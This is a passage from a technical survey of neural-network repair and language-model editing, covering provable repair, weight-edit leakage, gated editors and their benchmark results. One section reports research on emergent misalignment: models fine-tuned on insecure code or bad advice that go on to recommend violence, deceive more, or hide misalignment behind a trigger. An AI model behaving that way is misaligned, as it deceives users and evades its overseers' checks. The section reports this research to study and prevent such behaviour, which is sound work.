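| APRNN | 93.4% | 80.3% | 56.2% | 99.8 s |
| ProRepair | 95.6% | 88.1% | 81.9% | 1.6 s |

REASSURE did not change accuracy on clean digits, but it fixed almost no new foggy ones. Ma and colleagues write that it "essentially acts as a look-up table". More patches would not solve this, because people will keep sending new foggy digits. Each patch is also large when there are many inputs. For Fu and Li's digit classifier, with 784 inputs and 512 hidden units, the inequalities for one region contain up to about 400,000 numbers before the program removes redundant inequalities, compared with about 270,000 parameters in the whole classifier.

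ProRepair did better than the decoupled network and APRNN on both clean and corrupted digits, so a repair that generalises more does not always do more damage. A verifier first finds a small box of hidden states that all lead to the right answer, and ProRepair then adjusts the early layers until the failed input's hidden state falls inside the box. The hidden states of similar inputs tend to move with it. But the changed weights affect every input, and ProRepair does not guarantee the answers for inputs outside the specification.

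The decoupled network's weak result on fog contrasts with Sotoudeh and Thakur's gain of 42.9 points. The networks differed, but Sotoudeh and Thakur's specification may also matter, since each of its lines covers every amount of fog between a clean image and a foggy one.

Patching hidden states instead of inputs is a possible compromise. Photos with similar hidden states could then share a fix, but locality is guaranteed only for the hidden states, so a fix may change the network's output for two photos that look unrelated. Fu and Li tried this in a version of AlexNet, an image classifier with about 60 million parameters, by starting the patch at one of the last layers. After they repaired the network's errors on 50 photos, its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 81.3%, compared with 68.9% for a decoupled network.

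### Splitting the input space to repair it

For a property that covers a whole range of inputs, ProRepair splits the range as a verifier does, but it repairs inputs that violate the property before each new attempt at a proof. In a test on 36 ACAS Xu networks that violated a safety property, it repaired all 36 in 1 to 21 seconds, splitting the range into 22 to 445 smaller ones. APRNN repaired eight of the 36. It has to check every corner of a range. A box with 16 inputs has 65,536 corners, and checking them can take more than 10,000 seconds and 200 GB of memory.

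The splitting makes the proof possible, but the repair can still change the network's behavior outside the repaired region, because all the ranges share one set of weights. Ma and colleagues had no public training or test data for these networks with which to measure any resulting damage. An engineer would need to verify the other safety properties again before using a repaired network.

### Repairing transformers

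REASSURE does not work on transformers, which contain operations other than ReLU and so do not divide their inputs into linear regions. Provable repair methods for these larger models change a single layer near the output instead of repairing individual regions.

*Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (Nawas, Tao and Thakur, 2024) repairs image classifiers with up to roughly 300 million parameters. Its method, PRoViT, changes only the last layer. Two versions fine-tune the whole layer, while the linear-program version changes only the weights for labels that appear among the repaired images. If those labels are "traffic light" and "street sign", the scores for the other 998 labels stay the same on every photo, so the classifier's answer can change only to or from one of the two edited labels. The repair is limited to certain labels, but it could still affect any photo.

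The linear-program version of PRoViT repaired 10,000 weather-damaged photos with 20 different labels in about 52 minutes. Drawdown was 0.02 points, and accuracy on similar photos rose by 31.7 points. The test covered 1,000 labels, so accuracy on those 20 could have changed by more than the average. The low drawdown depends on the type of model. On ResNet152, an older kind of image classifier, repairing 2,000 photos caused a drawdown of 11.3 points, and Nawas and colleagues have no theoretical explanation for the difference.

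Other researchers give up the guarantee to change deeper layers. *RepTran* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) searches for better values for suspicious weights in a 12-block vision transformer. Its average repair rate was 74.7% across 18 sets of errors, most of which contained only a few dozen images.

*WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repairs text classifiers built on BERT and DistilBERT, two small language models. The failures were 47 to 108 sentences or sentence pairs that attackers had altered to fool the model. WARP changes the layer just before the output layer. It looks for the smallest change that scores the right label clearly above the others on every failed input and keeps the existing label highest on a preservation set, a sample of 200 to 800 inputs whose labels should stay the same. The calculation relies on a linear approximation, so WARP repeats it several times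 and then checks the result on the actual model.

After the repair, the model correctly classified all the repaired inputs and the entire preservation set. Hsu and colleagues also tested 500 to 2,000 other inputs that it had classified correctly just before the repair. Accuracy on these fell to about 92% for judging sentiment and about 85% for judging whether one sentence follows from another. On new attacks, accuracy rose from about 23% to between 65% and 69% for sentiment, but by less than 10 percentage points for the other task.

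The guarantee therefore covered every input on the two lists, but up to a sixth of the correct answers on other inputs changed. Without a preservation set, accuracy on those other inputs fell to nearly zero. A larger preservation set protected more of them but left the model more vulnerable to new attacks.

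## How far weight edits and narrow fine-tuning spread in language models

Developers who edit facts in large language models also preserve the model's answers on a sample of inputs and rely on this to preserve its answers on the rest. Most of their methods work on dense models, which use every weight for every input, so a small update can change answers unrelated to the edited fact. Fine-tuning on a narrow task can have even wider effects, changing how a model behaves on topics absent from the fine-tuning data.

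### Changing one fact in a weight matrix

Suppose a drug company sells a medicine to a rival, and a pharmacy wants its chatbot to name the new owner. A locate-then-edit method finds the weights that matter most for recalling who owns the medicine and changes only those. The best-known examples are ROME (Meng et al., 2022), MEMIT (Meng et al., 2023) and AlphaEdit (Fang et al., 2025).

To locate the weights a model uses to recall a fact, researchers usually replace the hidden states at one layer with those from another input and measure how much the model's answer changes. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) write in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos* that, in such tests, recall often depends most on a few middle layers, especially their multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts that process each token separately.

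The editing methods treat the MLP's last weight matrix, W, as a lookup table. When the model reads the end of the subject's name, here the name of the medicine, the MLP computes a list of numbers called a key, k. Multiplying the key by W gives a second list, the value v = Wk, which later layers use to produce the answer. The program searches for a new value that leads to the new answer, then changes W so the same key produces that value.

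Let K₁ contain the keys of the facts to change, V₁ their new values, and K₀ the keys of the preservation set. The program looks for the update Δ that minimises:

‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ‖ΔK₀‖²

The first term is small when (W + Δ)K₁ ≈ V₁, meaning the edit works. The second is small when the update barely changes the values for the preserved keys, and λ sets the weight of this term. ROME edits one fact at a time, while MEMIT can edit many in one batch.

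AlphaEdit removes every component of the update that would affect a preserved key, so that ΔK₀ = 0 exactly, as Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*. This also protects any key that is a weighted sum of preserved keys, but it guarantees nothing about other keys.

A larger preservation set helps only up to a point. If the preserved keys span every direction a key can have, only a zero update satisfies the condition. An editor therefore has to leave some directions free, and the keys of other inputs may lie partly along them. The guarantee also applies to one matrix at a time, so if the method has edited an earlier layer, a preserved input may reach the later matrix with a different key.

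### How much of an edit leaks

Take a single fact whose key k has length 1, and let r be the change that its value needs. The smallest update that achieves this is:

Δ = r kᵀ

This works because Δk = r(kᵀk) = r. For any other input whose key k′ also has length 1:

Δk′ = r(kᵀk′) = r × cos(k, k′)

An input whose key has a cosine similarity of 0.3 to the edited key therefore receives 30% of the change, and an input whose key is at right angles to the edited key receives none. This share depends only on the keys, not on whether the two inputs have related meanings.

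The answer does not necessarily move in proportion to the change an input receives. A 30% share of the change may leave the old answer ranked first, or it may be enough to replace it if the decision was close. Later layers can also strengthen or weaken the effect.

An editor can cancel the leak for a chosen input, but this may increase the leak for other inputs. The table shows an example where each key has only two numbers.

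| Input | Key | Share of the change, smallest update | Share after protecting the second input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited fact | (1, 0) | 100% | 100% |
| Protected fact | (0.30, 0.95) | 30% | 0% |
| Another fact | (0.30, −0.95) | 30% | 60% |

Protecting one neighbouring key from the edit doubles the unintended change to the other. Real keys have thousands of numbers, so the extra change may fall in directions that few inputs use, but the update must still be larger. A result in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) implies that leaving a key untouched requires an update at least 1/√(1 − d²) times as large as the smallest one that makes the edit, where d is the key's cosine similarity to the edited key. The update must be about 5% larger for a similarity of 0.3 and about seven times as large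 for 0.99.

### Some spread is wanted

An edit to one fact should also change the facts that follow from it. Once the medicine has a new owner, the chatbot should change its answer about where the owner has its headquarters, but not its answer about the active ingredient. The scope of the edit includes some facts that look quite different from the edited one and excludes others about the same medicine, so similarity between keys is a poor guide to what the edit should change.

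Huang and colleagues measured both kinds of spread on GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion parameters. They used RippleEdits, a benchmark that pairs each edit with neighbouring facts, and separated the neighbours that should change from those that should stay the same. Averaged over five editing methods, 62.5% of the facts that should change were updated correctly. The model no longer gave the right answer for 64.7% of the facts that should stay the same.

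AlphaEdit had the highest rate of such losses, 71.2%, even though it protects the preservation set exactly. These neighbours are close to the edit, so the rate for ordinary questions should be lower.

The losses were more common when the keys of the preserved facts were closer to the edited key, as the leak formula predicts. For facts that should change, moderately close keys helped the edit carry over, but very close keys could prevent it, because one matrix then has to map nearly identical keys to different values.

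Huang and colleagues propose a method that chooses the new values for the whole neighbourhood together and rejects edits that it predicts will fail. On Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, it rejected 3.7% of the requests. It scored 72.4% and 63.8% on two tests of whether edits preserved facts they were not supposed to change, compared with 55.7% and 41.4% for AlphaEdit. This is a large improvement, but the edits still failed more than a quarter of the checks in each test.

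### Spread between unrelated facts

Baser and colleagues distinguish two kinds of ripple effect, following Wang and colleagues (2025). An edit can affect other facts about the same entity, or it can affect facts that seem unrelated but have similar hidden states. A test that checks only the edited entity will miss the second kind, in which an edit to a political fact might, for example, change an answer about music.

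CLaRE tries to predict, before anyone makes an edit, how much editing one fact will change a model's output for another. For each fact, it records the hidden state at the end of the subject's name, in the deepest of the layers that matter most for recall. It then computes the cosine similarity between two facts' hidden states. The researchers tested it on three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using five editing methods and 1,000 pairs of facts per model. They edited one fact in each pair and measured how much the model's output changed for the other.

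CLaRE's scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.92 with these changes, where 1 is a perfect ranking. An earlier method that compares gradients reached 0.31 to 0.69. CLaRE compares hidden states rather than keys, but the result fits the leak formula well.

The correlations are probably somewhat inflated. The team chose pairs that covered a wide range of effect sizes, which tends to produce a higher correlation than random pairs would. A second analysis in the same paper, using one of the two measures of change, also gives lower correlations for Llama 3, at 0.62 to 0.71 compared with 0.80 to 0.88 in the main results.

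Baser and colleagues also mapped 11,427 facts by linking every pair with a similarity above 0.7. In GPT-J, the fact that Kate Winslet is a UK citizen had links to 1,257 others, or 11%. One cluster contained 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 88% of its links joined facts about different subjects.

Each cluster is a region defined by the model's hidden states, and it could supply the preservation set for an edit to any fact inside it. Nobody has shown that this reduces the damage, since the team used CLaRE only to predict effects. An edit's effects also spread beyond its cluster, because the 0.7 cut-off is arbitrary.

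### Spread through shared wording

Hidden states reflect wording as well as meaning. Rizwan and colleagues compared sets of three prompts, such as "Justin Fleming was originally from", "Justin Fleming was native to" and "Andrew Durante is originally from". The first two ask for the same fact, but the models' hidden states were often more similar for the first and third. The problem was less severe in later layers but persisted. An edit to the answer for the first prompt could therefore fail to change the answer for the second, yet change the answer for the third, which is about a different person.

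The team then used AlphaEdit to make 2,000 edits to Llama 3, one after another, and asked the model about facts the edits should not have affected. They phrased each question two ways, once with the wording of an edit and once with very different wording.

| Effect on unrelated prompts after 2,000 edits | Same wording as an edit | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| The most likely next token changed | 56.6% | 49.3% |
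| An answer from the edits appeared among the 50 most likely tokens | 8.5% | 4.3% |

Prompts that shared wording with an edit were affected most, but the gap was only about seven percentage points. The model's top token also changed on nearly half of the reworded prompts, so most of the spread did not depend on shared wording. Some of these changes may be harmless, because a model can begin the same answer with a different token. Still, the top token changed on about half of the unrelated prompts, even though the editing method guarantees no change on its preserved keys.

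### How leaks add up

An edit may have too little effect on other inputs to notice, but the effects of many edits can add up. If an input's key has a similarity of just 0.03 to each of 1,000 edited keys, each edit applies 3% of its change to that input. If these changes are equal in size, they total about 95% of a full edit (√1,000 × 0.03) when they point in unrelated directions, and 30 times a full edit when they point in the same direction.

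*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) tested single edits and long sequences of edits under realistic conditions. Yang, Sun and colleagues built a set of 19,249 questions from three existing question-answering datasets and used six editing methods to try to correct answers that a model had got wrong. After single edits, Llama 2 answered 38.5% of the edited questions correctly, compared with about 96% in earlier reports.

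The difference came mainly from how earlier researchers scored the answers. Many fed the model the correct tokens as it wrote, so an early mistake could not lead to others. They also cut off the answer at the length of the correct one. Asked for the first woman nominated to India's upper house of parliament, one edited model gave the name the edit had inserted, then added that she was the first woman boxer to qualify for the Olympics. The old scoring would miss that addition. On Llama 3, ROME's edits succeeded 95.4% of the time when the researchers cut the answers to length, but only 47.8% when they let the model finish its answers.

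Single edits had only minor side effects on unrelated questions, but after 1,000 edits in a row, locality averaged 21.3% across the methods and models. This average overstates the locality of methods that change weights because it includes GRACE, which stores edits in a separate module and had perfect locality. Without GRACE, the average is about 4%. GRACE answered only about 2% of the edited questions correctly.

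Later edits also undid earlier ones. When Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to apply five batches of 20 edits to Llama 3, success on the first batch fell sharply as they added the others. MEMIT did best when it received all the edits in one batch, because it could then find a single update that fit them all, but in practice edit requests arrive over months.

A more recent experiment shows that the damage can appear suddenly. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents Output Vector Editing, which stops a model from reproducing passages of its training text. The method changes what a few chosen neurons add to the hidden state, and the change applies wherever the model uses those neurons. The team applied the same 100 requests in three different orders to OLMo-7B, an open model, and compared their method with an older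 one, REVS. They measured general damage by perplexity, which started at 16.59 and rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text.

| Requests applied | Passages suppressed, new method | Rise in perplexity, new method | Passages suppressed, REVS | Rise in perplexity, REVS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86.7% | 0.27 | 83.3% | 0.01 |
| 25 | 89.3% | 0.93 | 84.0% | 0.59 |
| 50 | 92.0% | 1.30 | 88.0% | 0.98 |
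| 100 | 98.0% | 52.88 | 89.0% | 2.10 |

The results after 50 requests would have given an engineer little reason to stop. At 100 requests, the rise with the new method ranged from 1.51 to 107.65, so the order of the same edits determined whether they did almost no harm or ruined the model. REVS was much more stable but suppressed less. With other ways of generating text, the model still produced 26% of the passages after REVS and 3.7% after the new method.

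General tests can also miss the damage from a single request. When Hakimi and colleagues applied each request to a fresh copy of the model, accuracy on standard tasks changed by less than 0.4 percentage points. But the model failed on 19.3% of other texts where the correct next token was one the edit had suppressed. The side effects were concentrated in such texts, which ordinary benchmarks rarely test.

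### When a narrow lesson changes everything else

Fine-tuning can change many weights at once and has no fixed target such as one key and one value. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws and then asked it questions unrelated to programming. Some answers recommended violence as a way to make quick money or argued for wiping out humanity. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

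Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, summarises an experiment that trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The trained model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, but only 6% of the time on a broader set of 48.

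Betley and colleagues also trained a model on nearly identical insecure code presented as teaching material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The code alone therefore cannot explain the spread, which seems to depend heavily on what the examples imply about their writer's intentions.

Nadaf did not reproduce this difference in the answers of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B. Training on insecure code made 1.8% to 5.2% of its answers misaligned, and training on the educational version made 4.5% to 8.0% misaligned. The first training step did increase the probability of misaligned answers more for the insecure code, as expected, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect the two datasets shared. The original contrast may therefore depend on the size or type of model.

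### An uneven effect

A single misalignment rate doesn't show which behaviours changed. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, using 3,202 test items. They left out items from the same domain as the training data, so a model trained on bad medical advice couldn't score as broadly misaligned just for giving more of it.

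They express each change as a share of the room the model had to get worse:

change = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceived in 50% of cases before fine-tuning and 70% afterwards, the change is 0.4. The table shows averages over the 13 datasets for five of the models.

| Model | All behaviours | Deception | Dangerous content | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.643 | 0.438 |
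| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.275 | 0.127 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.105 | 0.005 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.032 | 0.011 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Model size did not predict how far the training spread. Gemma-4-31B hardly changed on most behaviours but became much more deceptive. Ministral's high score may partly reflect lost ability, because it also scored 6.7 percentage points lower on tests of general capability.

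The fine-tuning may have had less influence on Qwen3.8-27B, which would be a simpler explanation for its near-zero result than newer models resisting the effect. Domingues and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small added matrices. Only 16 of this model's 64 layers use ordinary attention, and LoRA did not change the components that replace attention in the other 48.

Scores on the eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected were a good estimate of how much a model's behaviour had changed overall, but a poor guide to which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Models trained on insecure code scored an average of 0.00 on the eight questions, yet the training raised discrimination by 0.18. A developer who relied on the usual questions could wrongly conclude that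 the effects of training had stayed local.

These results come from one training run per combination of model and dataset, so another run might give different figures. For 12 of the datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained matching models on the same prompts with good answers, and misalignment in these models hardly changed. The bad answers, rather than fine-tuning in general, therefore caused the shift.

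### Why the general lesson may be easier to learn

Suppose someone trains a model only on risky financial advice. The model might learn to give bad advice about money but good advice about everything else, or it might learn to give bad advice about everything. Both results can fit the training data equally well because every example is about money, so the outcome depends on which one training reaches more easily.

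According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared a general solution with a narrow one on measures of efficiency and stability, and found the general one much easier to achieve.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether changing the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the learning rate rises and falls during training, could make the effects of fine-tuning narrower. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice using different schedules. None clearly reduced broad misalignment at a similar training loss. In most of their experiments, the better a model learned the training data, the more misaligned it became elsewhere. Other changes to the training might still work, since this test varied only the schedule on one model and one dataset.

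Zhang and colleagues also compared hidden states before and after fine-tuning. The states for the training prompts and for unrelated test prompts moved in similar directions, which resembles the leak from a single edited key. However, the spread was uneven. The original model's hidden states for each test question predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in how aligned the answers would be after fine-tuning.

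### Whether training can prevent the spread

If a model uses the same internal features for many topics, some spread may be unavoidable. Nadaf found evidence for part of this view and also tested a way to prevent the spread. He gave Qwen2.5-14B the same text twice, first with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and then with one describing the speaker as cautious, so the difference in hidden states reflected only who was supposed to be speaking. The main directions of this difference in four unrelated domains overlapped about 650 times as much as random directions would. The model therefore had a shared representation of reckless speakers before anyone fine-tuned it to give bad advice.

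Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing these directions from its hidden states at every step. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing the same number of random directions instead left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the first set of directions to the original model, with no fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

This shows that training can prevent the broad effect, but not that it can confine a lesson to one region of the input space, because the model also stopped giving the narrow bad advice it was supposed to learn. Its score on that task fell from 0.902 to 0.000, though part of this result follows from the scoring method, since Nadaf judged both behaviours on the same alignment scale.

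The effect depended on when and how the directions were removed. Removing them only after fine-tuning, while the model was answering, eliminated about a third of the misalignment. Three attempts to edit them out of the fine-tuned weights failed, as did an attempt to block weight updates along them during training. Nadaf also cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) in which pushing a smaller model away from the bad persona during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%.

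A remedy for misalignment that appears to work still needs careful testing. Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that some common remedies hide misalignment instead of removing it, so the model passes the standard questions but misbehaves when a prompt contains the right trigger.

The evidence suggests that changes spread by default because representations are shared, but that what the training data imply can affect how much they spread. The best example is still the original control, which presented the same insecure code as teaching material and produced little broad misalignment, at least in GPT-4o. None of the experiments that constrained the model internally removed the broad behaviour while keeping the narrow one intact.

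A pharmacy that fine-tunes its chatbot on correct children's doses faces less risk of misalignment than these experiments might suggest, because training on good answers caused almost none. But that result concerns harmful behaviour, and the chatbot's other answers could still change.

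## Putting a fix behind a gate that decides when it applies

Weight edits affect other inputs because those inputs use the same weights. A developer can avoid this by freezing the original model, storing each correction separately, and adding a gate that decides whether a correction applies to the current input. As with the pharmacy's gated fix, side effects can occur only when the gate applies a correction to the wrong input. The developer can also undo a correction by deleting it, whereas a weight edit is hard to undo.

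How well a gated edit works depends on how accurately the gate identifies the inputs the edit should affect. SERAC identifies them with a trained classifier, GRACE uses distances between hidden states, and WISE uses the strength of a layer's response.

### SERAC: a trained scope classifier

Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, built SERAC from a list of edits and two small models. The scope classifier g(z, x) estimates the probability that input x is in the scope of edit z. The counterfactual model h(z, x) reads the edit together with the input and writes the new answer. If z* is the edit with the highest probability, the system returns:

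h(z*, x) if g(z*, x) ≥ 0.5, and the original model's answer otherwise

The classifier learns from pairs of edits and inputs, so someone has to supply examples both inside and outside the scope. The edits are entries in a list, so the order they arrive in doesn't matter.

With ten edits to a question-answering model, SERAC got 91% of in-scope questions right on a deliberately hard test, compared with 52% for the next best method. It changed 2.8% of the answers that should have stayed the same. One edit gave a new class for the warship USS Lawrence. A hard in-scope question asked whether the ship belonged to a different class, and a hard out-of-scope question asked for the class of the USS Sumner. The classifier made most of its mistakes on questions like these.

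| Inputs | Classifier accuracy, question answering | Classifier accuracy, fact-checking |
|---|---|---|
| In scope, easy | 98.5% | 90.9% (easy and hard together) |
| In scope, hard | 85.5% | |
| Out of scope, easy | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| Out of scope, hard | 96.7% | 70.6% |

When the gate applies the fix to an out-of-scope question, the answer is likely to be wrong, because the counterfactual model is small and has learned only to answer from an edit. It answered just 4% of the hard out-of-scope questions correctly.

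Compared with a classifier that embeds the edit and the input separately, a slower one that processes them together cut the share of wrongly changed answers from 2.9% to 0.9% in question answering and from 24.7% to 7.4% in fact-checking. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a single embedding may not preserve differences such as 105,000 versus 111,000 deaths.

### GRACE: a radius around each edit

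Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, designed GRACE for developers who have only the failed input and the right answer, with no examples of which other inputs the fix should cover. GRACE attaches a list of entries to one layer of the model, each with a key, a value and a radius. The key is the hidden state that entered the layer when the model failed, and GRACE trains the value to produce the right answer. For a new input, GRACE finds the key nearest to the hidden state entering the layer and, if the distance is less than that key's radius, replaces the layer's output with the stored value. Fixes therefore apply only inside balls in hidden-state space, and the original model answers alone outside them.

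Let d be the distance from a new edit's hidden state to the nearest key, r that key's radius, and r₀ the default radius. If d is greater than r + r₀, GRACE adds an entry with radius r₀. If not, a ball of radius r₀ around the new edit would overlap the key's existing ball. In that case, GRACE enlarges the existing ball if both edits have the same answer. If the answers differ, it adds a new entry and sets both radii to d/2, so that the balls only touch.

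Suppose the default radius is 3 and edit A names a medicine's new owner. Three paraphrases of the question lie at distances of 0.8, 1.5 and 2.5 from A's key. The pharmacy then adds edits B, C and D about the owners of other medicines. Each lies in a different direction from A, and A's key is the nearest existing key when each is added.

| New edit | Distance from A's key | A's radius afterwards | Paraphrases of A inside the radius |
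|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 3 | 3 of 3 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 2 of 3 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1 of 3 |
| D | 1 | 0.5 | 0 of 3 |

B's default ball would have overlapped A's, because each has a radius of 3 and their keys are only 4 apart. C and D each land on the edge of A's shrunken ball and halve its radius again. Ten splits of this kind would leave a radius of about 0.004. The original wording of A's question still works because its distance from the key is 0. A test that repeats the edited prompts would therefore not detect that the ball had shrunk.

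In *WISE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) used GRACE to make 15 edits to Llama 2. The radii shrank exponentially and the paraphrases fell outside them, whether the starting radius was 1, 3, 10 or 500. Wang and colleagues suspect that the hidden state of a prompt's last token, which GRACE uses as the key, represents meaning poorly in models that write text one token at a time.

The original results for GRACE were better, but they came from much smaller models. After 1,000 edits, a question-answering model with 60 million parameters scored 0.96 on the edited questions, and its score on its original test fell only from 0.72 to 0.69. GRACE needed just 137 keys because many edits shared an answer. In Hartvigsen and colleagues' sequences of 3,000 edits, a larger starting radius covered more unseen paraphrases but interfered more with unrelated inputs. *SAKE* (2025), which uses a similar threshold,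 shows the same trade-off on 150 edits.

GRACE did worse on a classifier of US Supreme Court documents. After 381 edits, the classifier's accuracy on the original test set had dropped from 99% to 81%. The weights had not changed, so the whole loss came from the gate applying edits to documents outside their scope.

### WISE: a second set of weights

WISE copies one weight matrix, W, from a middle-to-late layer and trains only the copy, W′. If k is the key that the layer computes for an input, the gate measures:

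s(x) = ‖(W′ − W)k‖

The score s(x) is the size of the change that the edits would make to the layer's output for input x. WISE uses the edited copy of the matrix only if s(x) is above a threshold, and uses the original matrix otherwise. Small changes that would affect the layer's output under an ordinary weight edit therefore have no effect.

During training, WISE pushes the score above 20 for edited questions and below 5 for unrelated text. It sets the threshold to the lowest score of any edit so far, so new edits can lower the threshold but never raise it. This makes the gate easier to trigger over time, whereas conflicting edits shrink GRACE's regions. After 1,000 edits, Llama 2 answered 77% of edited questions correctly with gate training and 84% without it, but the training raised locality from 72% to 100%.

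Some designs store fixes in small added networks, called experts, beside a frozen model. *Scalable Model Editing via Customized Expert Networks* (2024) trains one expert for each edit, plus a neuron that switches the expert on. MEMoE (2024) adds a group of experts beside a layer and sends inputs that need similar knowledge to the same expert. LiveEdit (2025) edits models that read images and text. It generates an expert for each edit, filters out experts that do not match the image, and blends the rest according to their relevance to the question. In all three, the gate is the component that selects experts. It has to be able to select none, or the experts will affect every input.

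### What happens as edits accumulate

Wang and colleagues compared the methods on Llama 2 with up to 1,000 edits in a row. They tested SERAC's approach using Defer, a simplified version that Hartvigsen and colleagues built.

| Method | Edits | Edited questions correct | Paraphrases correct | Unrelated answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defer | 1 | 68% | 58% | 56% |
| Defer | 100 | 20% | 12% | 27% |
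| Defer | 1,000 | 3% | 3% | 74% |
| GRACE | 1 | 99% | 36% | 100% |
| GRACE | 100 | 96% | 15% | 100% |
| GRACE | 1,000 | 93% | 8% | 100% |
| WISE | 1 | 98% | 92% | 100% |
| WISE | 100 | 90% | 81% | 100% |
| WISE | 1,000 | 77% | 72% | 100% |

Defer's collapse is weak evidence about SERAC, because Defer replaces the counterfactual model with a single layer and lacks SERAC's training examples. Mitchell and colleagues saw almost no decline with SERAC, but they stopped at 75 edits.

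GRACE's low scores on paraphrases may have a second cause besides shrinking radii. The unedited model already answered about 36% of the edit questions correctly, so a gate that missed every paraphrase should have left the score near 36%. GRACE scored 8%, which suggests that some paraphrases triggered a different edit's value, although the two figures may not have been scored in exactly the same way.

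WISE kept unrelated answers intact but lost some of its edits, because they all share the weights in the copied matrix. After 3,000 edits, its average score on edited questions and paraphrases was about 57%. A version with several copies reached about 60%. It chose the right copy only about 60% of the time; choosing correctly every time would have raised the score to 72.5%. Replaying some earlier edits while training each new copy raised the accuracy of that choice to nearly 88%.

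The perfect locality scores come from an easy test. The edits were questions such as which continent Berkner Island is in, while the unrelated questions were ordinary web searches, such as who wins football's golden boot if there is a tie. A gate can separate these two kinds of question without capturing what either kind means.

Even rare false triggers add up when any stored edit can trigger the gate. If each edit had an independent 0.01% chance of firing on an unrelated question, 1,000 edits would give a 9.5% chance that at least one fired. At 0.1% per edit, that chance would be 63%. Real errors are not independent, but a gate that works with ten edits may still fail with thousands.

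*On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (Singh, 2026) describes INLAY, an editor that stores an embedding of each edited question and forces the model to write the stored answer when a new question is similar enough. After 400 accumulated edits to GPT-2 XL, locality was 57% with a similarity threshold alone, and 100% when the best match also had to be clearly better than the second best. Testing one edit at a time cannot reveal the low locality that the second requirement fixes, because there is no second stored question to match.

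Singh also tested GRACE and WISE on about 2,000 edits, applying each edit separately rather than in sequence. WISE answered 86% of paraphrases correctly on Qwen2.5-7B but only 31% on Mistral-7B. GRACE scored close to zero even on the edited questions, far below the figures Wang and colleagues reported. The scoring method may explain part of the gap, since GRACE also did badly when Yang and colleagues let the model finish its own answers.

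### Where gates misfire

Similar wording often makes a gate fire on the wrong input. Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing*, studied GRACE and MELO, a related method with the same kind of gate. In the models' hidden states, "The twin city of Pittsburgh is" was often closer to "The twin city of Portsmouth is" than to "Pittsburgh is a twin city of". No single radius works then, because a ball large enough to include the paraphrase also includes the Portsmouth prompt. Rizwan and colleagues later found that edits to a model's weights also spread to prompts with shared wording.

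Storing several paraphrases as separate keys helps, but it makes the list grow quickly. On CounterFact, a set of edits that comes with unrelated prompts that look similar, GRACE needed 1,682 entries for 300 edits. Entries also shrink when they are crowded together, which can remove edits altogether.

Rizwan and colleagues' own method, PENME, trains a small network that maps hidden states into a new space before the gate compares them. For a pair of prompts at distance d in that space, the training loss is:

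½d² for an edit and its paraphrase, and ½ max(0, m − d)² for an edit and an irrelevant prompt

The first loss pulls paraphrases together, and the second pushes irrelevant prompts at least a distance m away. PENME then sets each edit's radius to the distance of its farthest training paraphrase, plus a small allowance. The allowance matters because new paraphrases tended to be farther from the edit than the training ones. New irrelevant prompts also tended to be closer than those in training, so a developer who judges a gate by its training examples will overestimate how well it separates paraphrases from irrelevant prompts.

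Questions about the same subject as the edit are another weak point. Singh compared several methods on 100 edits from RippleEdits, the benchmark of neighbouring facts that should or should not change with an edit. The comparison included a simple alternative that puts the edited fact in the prompt and leaves it up to the model whether to use it.

| Method | GPT-J: should change | GPT-J: should stay | Qwen2.5-7B: should change | Qwen2.5-7B: should stay |
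|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.6% | 17.0% | 4.3% | 37.2% |
| INLAY | 31.3% | 5.1% | 34.6% | 17.0% |
| WISE | 47.7% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 32.5% |
| Edited fact in the prompt | 45.7% | 27.6% | 45.3% | 40.8% |

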